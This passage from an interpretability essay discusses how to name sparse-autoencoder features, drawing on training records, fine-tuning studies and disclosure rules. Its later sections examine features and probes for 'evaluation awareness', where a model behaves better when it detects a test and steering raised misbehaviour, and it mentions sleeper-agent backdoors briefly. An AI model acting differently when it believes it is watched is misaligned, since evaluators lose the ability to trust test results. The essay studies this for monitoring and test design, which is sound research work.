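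A researcher could use such a record to judge whether a function is recent or has lapsed. But Bayazit and colleagues discard the sign of each effect when they calculate the shares, so a feature that first hindered correct answers and later helped would look the same as one that helped throughout. The horse feature's label depends on that difference. The tests also measure agreement rather than training loss. With Pythia's records, someone could delete a feature at each checkpoint, run the model on the training text from around that step and record whether the loss rises or falls. The results would form a real table like the invented one for the horse feature.

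A record of a feature's history would need to cover several layers. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) found that the effect of concepts on predictions shifted towards later layers during training in six of seven models under one way of selecting concepts, and in all seven under another. A researcher who watched only a middle layer might wrongly conclude that a function had disappeared when other layers had taken it over.

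### Features that fine-tuning changes

Researchers also use crosscoders to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. If a feature's decoder row is close to zero for the base model, fine-tuning appears to have created the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this inference is often wrong. The usual training penalty can shrink the row to zero even though the base model contains the concept, or other units may represent the concept in the base model.

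Their check scales the feature's direction in the chat model by the factor, β_base, that best fits the base model's activations. They find β_chat the same way from the chat model's activations. A ratio β_base/β_chat near 0 suggests that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models contain it equally. They ran this check separately for each of the two possible faults and found that most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had at least one. A crosscoder with a different sparsity rule largely avoided the problem. Its chat-specific features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

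Ge and colleagues' crosscoder also penalises long decoder rows, so it could date some features too late. However, they found a strong negative correlation (−0.87) between row length and a linear probe's error in recovering a feature's activity. This makes a large dating error less likely, though they didn't test for the second fault in the same way.

Even moderate fine-tuning can greatly change the readings of an old SAE. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and examined them with SAEs made for the original model. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on 2,000 examples of this task, the layer 22 activations still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original model's, but the similarity of the SAE units' values had fallen to 0.557.

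Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites features while leaving the overall activations almost unchanged. The contrast is less striking than it seems, since a cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees. These SAE units also have thresholds, so if a unit's threshold is 1 and its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its recorded value falls from 1.05 to 0. We therefore can't tell from the drop in similarity how many features began to respond to different things.

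Fine-tuning changed CLIP, a model that matches images with text, much more. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning erased about 80% of the concepts in its SAE. But after fine-tuning, the old SAE reconstructed the activations worse than a vector of zeros would have, so it is hard to tell whether a concept disappeared or moved to a direction the SAE didn't cover.

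On the historical account, whether a changed feature keeps its old content depends on why it changed. Suppose pre-training gave a feature the function of tracking legal disclaimers, and fine-tuning on arithmetic makes it also respond to long division. If this response lowers the fine-tuning loss, the feature has probably gained a new function. If the response is only a side effect, the feature still represents disclaimers and makes an error whenever it responds to long division. On the correlational account, the label would change in either case.

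If restoring the feature's old activity in the fine-tuned model raises the loss on the fine-tuning task, the new response was useful. Chopra's experiment offers candidates for this test, because fine-tuning on each task disrupted some features that seemed unrelated to that task. But Chopra looked up the features' existing labels and did not write new ones for the fine-tuned models, so we don't know how many labels would have changed.

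### When co-occurrence is the history

Sometimes researchers can explain an arrangement of features from the training data alone. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, converted Wikipedia text into 1.6 million lists, each recording which of 10,000 common words a stretch of text contained. They trained small networks to compress these lists and rebuild them. The network gives each word i a direction w_i and reconstructs its presence as

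x̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖²x_i + Σ_{j≠i}(w_i·w_j)x_j + b_i).

Here x_i is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b_i is a constant. The sum is the contribution from other words. These contributions help when words tend to occur together, though earlier work mostly treated them as noise.

In Prieto and colleagues' network, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as researchers had already seen in language models, and "Christmas" lay close to December. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and a standard statistical analysis of the word lists produces the same circle without any network. The circle disappeared when the researchers gave the network more capacity, so it came from both the word statistics and the network's limited capacity.

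In this case, the correlational and historical accounts rely on the same facts if the reference dataset is the training data, but they can differ with other data. For example, "Christmas" probably occurs with "summer" more often in Australian newspapers than on Wikipedia, but that wouldn't change why the network placed "Christmas" near December.

The outputs for rare words are a more interesting case. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in ordinary passages but almost not at all when each appeared alone. For "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. As an invented illustration, suppose the word itself contributes 0.4, each of two surnames contributes 0.3, and the constant is −0.5:

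| Words present | Output for "Beatles" |
|---|---|
| "Beatles" alone | 0 |
| "Beatles" and both surnames | 0.5 |
| Both surnames without "Beatles" | 0.1 |

Someone looking at this output's activity might label it "passage about the Beatles and their members". But training compared the output with the presence of the word "Beatles", so its history supports a label for the word. If the word appears alone, the output's zero is an error under the word label but arguably correct under the passage label. However, the researchers chose this output's target, and Prieto and colleagues did not collect labels for it.

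They also built networks whose structure did not come from co-occurrence. One learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair occurred together more than another. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, because they were useful for the task. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing them reduced it to 22.4%.

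A network trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, also arranged its inputs in a circle, even without such correlations. The month circle and the number circle look alike but have different histories, so a researcher could not identify the cause from the shape alone.

A single feature may sometimes be too small a unit for a historical label. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs often divide a continuous concept among many units that respond to different parts of it. If several units cover different ranges of temperature, for example, the model's training may have favoured the whole scale, and the boundaries between the units may come from the SAE.

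### Known causes and disagreements between labels

Ordinary training records can't always show which of two possible causes shaped a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that networks sometimes merge correlated features into one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that if two features always occur together in the activations, an SAE cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the case of the watermarked horse photographs, a researcher would have to change the data to find out whether the horses or the watermark had shaped the feature.

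Ravichander and colleagues' networks are the clearest case in which the correlational and historical accounts disagree for a reason the experimenters controlled. Probes recovered tense from the networks' activations, although tense could not help with the training task. The activations therefore represent tense on the correlational account, but on the historical account this training did not give them that function. The accounts disagree here about whether the activations represent tense at all, not about which of two names suits a feature.

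Other experiments with known causes do not compare labels. Qin and colleagues (2025), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that the complexity and diversity of training data affect whether a language model adopts shortcuts or systematic rules. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that comparisons of base and fine-tuned models have revealed mechanisms behind "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger. Because the trigger is known, someone could check labels against it by asking people who don't know about it to name the related features, which is different from finding a mechanism.

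Feature labels made with and without training records would be fairly simple to compare on a small model. A researcher could add a made-up code to 950 of 1,000 training passages about horses and to 50 passages about other things. One group of labellers would see only ordinary text, which never contains the code, and a second group would see the training records. If a feature responded strongly to the code and weakly to horses, the first group would probably label it "horses" and the second might name the code. The researcher would also need to train a copy of the model without the code to see which features depended on it. Philosophers could still disagree about the feature's content, as they would about the watermark, but the experiment would show how often labels based on ordinary text miss a known cause.

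None of these studies labelled the same features once from ordinary text and once from their training history, so they don't show how often the two labels disagree. Chen and colleagues' two SAE examples suggest agreement, but two examples are very weak evidence about millions of features. A random sample of 100 features would give a useful estimate. If the labels disagreed for 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 6% to 17%.

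## Naming features when the training history is unavailable

Researchers can compare labels made with and without training records only if somebody kept the records and will share them. For most models people use, outsiders have neither the training data nor the checkpoints, so they have to name features without them.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each kind of information a company disclosed about its flagship model. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not fully comparable because 55 of the indicators were new. Training data was the weakest area. Five indicators covered the data's size, languages and subject areas, outside access to it, and whether anyone could replicate it from the description. Companies averaged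 15% on these, and eight scored zero. Only IBM scored on all five. About half of the companies disclosed their training stages and objectives, and seven named the models they had derived their own from.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal its training history. Five of the 13 models in the index had open weights, but three of their developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged only about 30 points overall. The index covers only companies, so it leaves out non-profit projects such as Pythia and OLMo.

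The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must list the large public datasets it used, describe what it scraped from the web and when, and name the top 10% of the domains it scraped (fewer for small firms). Since August 2026, a provider that publishes no summary has risked a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The campaign group Open Future complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the summary template accepts broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets, where the group had proposed precise figures.

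Compliance has improved quickly, at least in the number of training-data summaries published. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article on Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. By early December the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 80 summaries, including some from all three companies, and listed 46 models for which it could find none. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades the summaries, gives most of those from leading labs a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. An August review, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), found that most providers named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, without giving the version, and that no provider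 had listed the websites it crawled.

Even a complete and accurate summary would not contain a feature's history. The template is meant mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, and its main sections do not cover the order of training, the checkpoints or the loss on particular examples. A summary could still help a researcher choose a realistic reference dataset. It could also rule out some functions for a feature, since training can't have selected a feature for tracking an event that happened after all the data was collected.

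Many models are also derived from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the teacher wrongly captions cows at night as "horse". The student then lowers its loss by making the same mistake. If a feature responds to both horses and cows at night, its response to the cows raised the loss in the teacher's training but lowers it in the student's. The feature could therefore have the function of tracking "horse" in the teacher and "horse or cow at night" in the student. A researcher who didn't know about the teacher would have no reason to suspect this difference.

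Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose a neuron in one model has weights of (1, 0) for horse-like outline and darkness, so it responds only to the outline. The matching neuron in another model has weights of (0, 1) and responds only to darkness. The merged neuron has weights of (0.5, 0.5) and responds to a mixture that neither training run selected for. If a developer tried twenty merges and published the best one, they selected the whole model, and that selection is weak evidence about the function of any single neuron.

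### What makes a label true and what counts as evidence for it

Missing training records affect the accounts differently. On the use-based account, a feature's effects help to make its label true, so measuring them means measuring part of what the label is about. On the historical account, those effects are only evidence about what happened in training.

The historical account can still be useful without records. A DNA test on samples taken today can establish that a man is a woman's biological father, even though that depends on something that happened before she was born. Similarly, a feature's label could be true because of a training history that nobody has seen, and a researcher could have good reasons to believe it. The possibility of a model that matches a trained one purely by chance doesn't undermine those reasons, because nobody will ever come across such a model.

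The DNA test is reliable because biologists know in detail how parents pass on DNA. Interpretability researchers know much less about the traces that selection leaves in a network's weights, so their conclusions about function should usually be more tentative.

Chalmers compares interpretability with radical interpretation, a project that David Lewis and Donald Davidson described in the 1970s. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Davidson's interpreter knows only how a person behaves. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model is in roughly the position of Davidson's interpreter, while one who has the weights is closer to Lewis's. But if the historical account is right, even complete knowledge of Karl's present state would not settle what he means, because the physical facts would have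 to include his past.

### Inferring a purpose from a form

Archaeologists often infer what an object was for without any record of who made it or why. The Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device from an ancient Greek shipwreck, includes a gear with 223 teeth. Eclipses repeat in a cycle of 223 lunar months, and that number would be a strange coincidence in a device made for something else. The inference fails for Roman dodecahedra, hollow bronze objects with twelve faces and a round hole in each. More than a hundred survive, but archaeologists still disagree about what they were for, because the shape loosely fits many uses without closely matching any.

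A researcher can look for a close fit between feature and concept in a network too. If deleting a feature raises the loss on passages about horses and hardly anywhere else, the best explanation is probably that training kept the feature because it helped predict text about horses. The evidence is stronger if the test passages resemble the likely training data.

Inferring a feature's function from its form can go wrong in several ways. Two properties may have coincided in training, as with the horses and the watermark, and then the feature's form fits both. A feature's activity may also still reflect a function that it lost in later training. Some effects never had a function, like the thump of the heart. And part of an SAE unit's form comes from the SAE's own training, as the experiments on random networks showed.

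### Four ways to choose a name

One policy is to name a feature after what it is active on and to state the dataset. Anyone with the weights can check such a name, and it claims little beyond the data. This policy is the best one for predicting when the feature will be active on similar inputs. It also provides what monitoring mostly requires, if the dataset resembles the conversations the model will have in use. But it is a poor guide to steering. For example, the feature for business competition promotes the word "war". The policy also never lets a researcher say that the feature itself made a mistake.

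Naming by use fills some of these gaps. Liu and Deng argue that a description of the text that activates a feature, however accurate, can't specify what would change if someone suppressed the feature. A name based on deletion experiments does, so it is the natural choice for anyone who wants to steer a model. It also helps a monitor distinguish activity that influences the output from activity that doesn't. It is less helpful for predicting when the feature will be active, and researchers can use it to identify errors only if they supply a standard of success.

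A researcher can also infer the function that training probably selected and mark the name as inferred. The best argument for this policy is that only it lets us count a false alarm as the feature's own mistake without relying on a standard the researcher supplies. The inferred function may also help predict the effect of more training of the same kind, which should tend to remove the mistakes. However, the guess may be wrong in ways that nobody can detect, and even a correct guess can mislead a monitor. In the vervet example, someone who expected an eagle at every eagle call would usually be wrong.

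The philosopher Frances Egan defends a deflationary view that suggests another policy. Egan separates the mathematical function that a mechanism computes from the everyday description that theorists attach to it. Some cells early in the visual system compute a function of light intensities, and would compute the same function in any surroundings. Egan calls the label "edge detector" a gloss, a description that helps people see how the computation is useful to an animal in its normal environment. Baker and colleagues point out that, if carrying information is enough for representation, such a cell plausibly represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small part of a texture at once. On Egan's view, a theorist can choose whichever description is most useful, and there is no further fact about which is correct.

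Applied to features, this means that the weights and activations provide the scientific explanation, and a label such as "horse" is an aid to the researcher. The view explains well why biologists have learned so much about frogs' brains while philosophers still disagree about what the frog's state represents. Williams and colleagues take a similar attitude to the choice of vehicles, arguing that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding, not by whether it matches a single true structure.

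A gloss can still be bad if it leads people to expect things that don't happen. The main problem for safety work is that different people find different glosses useful. A developer who wants to release a model and an auditor who wants to delay it might prefer different names for the same feature, and on Egan's view neither could appeal to a deeper fact about the feature's content. They could still settle many disputes by checking which name better predicts the model's behaviour.

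| Policy | Predicting activity | Monitoring | Steering | Attributing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on a stated dataset | good on similar inputs | good if the data match real use | poor | not possible |
| Use | poor | shows whether activity matters | good | needs a chosen standard |
| Inferred function | fair | risky if false alarms are common | fair | possible if the inference is right |
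| Gloss | depends on the purpose | depends on the purpose | depends on the purpose | relative to the purpose |

For most practical purposes, a researcher doesn't need to know a feature's training history. The naming policies conflict mainly when someone tries to fit everything into one short name.

### A feature labelled "the model is being tested"

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose an auditor finds a feature with the label "the model is being tested" and tries it on two kinds of prompt. These numbers are invented:

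| Prompts | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction that is not a test | 8 | 2 |
| Realistic tests | 2 | 8 |

With only ten prompts of each kind, the true rates are uncertain, roughly 49–94% for fiction and 6–51% for realistic tests. But if the two rates were equal, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time. On these 20 prompts, "fiction" describes the feature's activity with an F1 of 0.8, and "test" with an F1 of 0.2.

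Whatever the feature represents, the result rules out using it alone to detect tests. Suppose the auditor monitors 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are fiction and 100 are realistic tests, and nothing else activates the feature. At these rates, it would be active in 800 fiction conversations and 20 tests. Only about 2.4% of the conversations that activated it would be tests, and the auditor would miss 80 of the 100 tests.

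The result does not show whether the activity on fiction is an error. Imagine two training histories that happen to produce the same weights:

| Training prompts | Times active | Change in loss each time, history A | Change in loss each time, history B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests set in invented scenarios | 1,000 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Stories that were not tests | 1,000 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The feature's activity reduces the loss by 400 in both histories. In history A, the feature persisted because it helped on tests, though it did some harm on stories. It detects tests by their artificial look, as the frog detects flies by their size and movement, so its activity on a story is a mistake. In history B, it helped equally on tests and stories, so its function is to track invented scenarios and its activity on a story is correct. An auditor who has only the weights can't tell which history took place.

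The auditor should at least add the two missing groups, fictional tests and realistic prompts that are not tests. Suppose the feature is active on nine of ten fictional tests and one of ten ordinary realistic prompts. Being fictional then raises the rate of activity by 70 percentage points, while being a test raises it by only 10. This strengthens the case for describing the activity as "fiction" but doesn't settle the question of error.

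Deleting the feature while the model processes the eight stories would provide a different kind of evidence. If the model had been saying that it was probably in a test and stopped after the deletion, later layers were presumably treating the stories as tests, which would support the use-based conclusion that the feature misrepresented them. If the model only became less likely to use words such as "character" and "plot", "fiction" would be the better name for the feature.

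Even the name "test" would not mean that the model believes it is being tested. The feature could be active because a teacher asked the model for help writing an exam.

### Published disputes about test detectors

The nearest real case concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's testing that the company published with it, compares an early version of the model with the final one. Anthropic looked for SAE features whose activity had risen on tests of misbehaviour, and picked out four for further study:

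| Label | Some of the words it promotes |
|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | "fake", "fraud", "suspicious" |
| Fictional content and entities | "fictional" |
| Machine-generated text | "lorem" (from a standard placeholder text) |
| Rationalism and AI safety | "AI", "Reddit" |

An automated pipeline wrote most of the labels in the study, but people wrote these four to replace the automated ones. None of the four labels mentions a test, yet Anthropic treats the features as possibly representing or supporting "evaluation awareness", the model's recognition that it is being tested.

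The evidence for this comes mainly from steering. On 100 prompts that invited misbehaviour, the model's output mentioned being in a test more than 80% of the time, and the model never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed 14 directions one at a time, including the four features. Suppressing each direction reduced the mentions of testing, and suppressing some raised the rate of misbehaviour to at most 8–9%. Suppressing ten random SAE features at the same strength reduced the mentions less and never caused misbehaviour. The effects are therefore unlikely to come from steering strength alone, although Anthropic chose the strengths by trial and error to make the effects visible.

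These results show that the features affect the model's behavior, but the results are consistent with two different labels. Suppressing a feature that represents "this content is fake" could make the model take a staged email as real and act on it. The model would also stop remarking on the test, since it would have no reason to suspect one. Suppressing a feature that represents "I am being tested" could have the same results.

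The choice of name matters to anyone who designs tests. If the feature tracks fake content, a test built from real emails should leave it inactive, and the model should behave more as it does in ordinary use. If it tracks tests, it might stay active whenever the model detected some other sign of a test, and realistic emails alone would not be enough to deactivate it. Anthropic calls for more realistic tests, but its experiments don't distinguish the two possibilities.

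Anthropic also had an earlier version of the model, which outsiders lack. The company argues that the rise in the "fake or suspicious content" feature during training probably accounts for part of the fall in misbehaviour on these tests. This claim about the feature's history doesn't yet establish its function. A label based on training history would require evidence that training rewarded the feature's activity, and the rise could instead be a side effect of some other change. In runs without steering, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

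Rival labels have mattered for probes too. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary users' prompts, which is a common way to look for evaluation awareness. Devbunova then varied the format and the source of the prompts separately and trained a second probe on all four combinations. The figures are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

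| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts standing in for tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary users' prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe clearly detects the benchmark format, so "looks like a benchmark" is a much better label for it than "is a test".

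Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but this is less certain. The casual "tests" were opening lines from a dataset of dialogues, and both groups of non-tests came from one collection of users' prompts, so the probe could have done well by recognising those sources. It also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, although they obviously come from tests. In contrast, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that probes on the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did recognise safety tests, and suggests that the tests already seem artificial to the model, which makes "artificial" another rival label. A forum post, *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in Gemma 3*, describes features chosen for evaluation awareness that were more active in more contrived scenarios, though it covers only four.

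Researchers often build such directions by subtracting the model's activations on one set of prompts from those on another. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and argues that this matching makes the resulting direction unlikely to capture anything unrelated. Matching rules out many other explanations, but the test version of a prompt could refer explicitly to a benchmark, so the direction might track the mention of a test.

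*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that directions built from different wordings of "this is an evaluation" agreed far less with one another than directions built from the same wording with different examples. The paper recommends using many wordings and reporting the score for each. That would also be a good rule for anyone who names a direction after the prompts that produced it.

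### A label that records its evidence

These cases suggest that a label for a safety-relevant feature should keep the different kinds of evidence apart. For the invented test detector, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Short name | Invented scenarios |
| Feature | Model version, layer, SAE and unit number |
| Active on | 8 of 10 pieces of fiction that are not tests and 2 of 10 realistic tests; English prompts written by the auditor |
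| Changes downstream | Deleting it on the 8 active stories reduces remarks about testing from 5 stories to 1; deleting random features leaves 4 or 5 |
| Presumed function | Tracking invented scenarios (low confidence); rival: tracking tests; no training records available |

An outsider who has the weights can fill in every field except the last, the feature's presumed function, which has to be inferred. If the developer later releases training checkpoints, a researcher can revise that field without changing the others. Someone who prefers Egan's view can leave it blank and treat the short name as a gloss.

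The most obvious objection is the amount of computation required. Deleting each unit of a million-unit SAE on 100 prompts would take 100 million runs of the model, not counting controls. Doing the same for ten features would take only 1,000, so researchers could reserve the full record for features that somebody relies on in a safety decision and use ordinary automated labels for the rest.

A long record is hard to read, and most people will remember only the short name, which is a reason to choose a cautious one. The name "invented scenarios" will probably lead to fewer wrong conclusions than "knows it is being tested". Anthropic's system card already partly follows this approach. It uses fairly literal labels, prints examples of the text that activates each feature next to the words the feature promotes, and discusses evaluation awareness separately.

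The most serious objection seems to be false precision, because readers can mistake a stated confidence for a measurement. Suppose an auditor starts by considering the two functions equally likely, and assumes that a feature selected for tracking fiction would be active on 80% of fiction and 15% of realistic tests, while one selected for tracking tests would be active on 30% and 60%. Given the results from the 20 prompts, "fiction" is then about 5,400 times as likely as "tests".

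But a feature can perform its function badly. If a feature selected for tracking tests responded to their artificial look, it might be active on 70% of fiction and only 25% of realistic tests. The same 20 prompts would then favour "fiction" by only about 1.3 to 1. Nearly all the apparent certainty came from the auditor's assumption about how well a test detector would work. Without training records, the auditor has little evidence for any such assumption, so it is more honest to report "low confidence" with a reason than to give a percentage.
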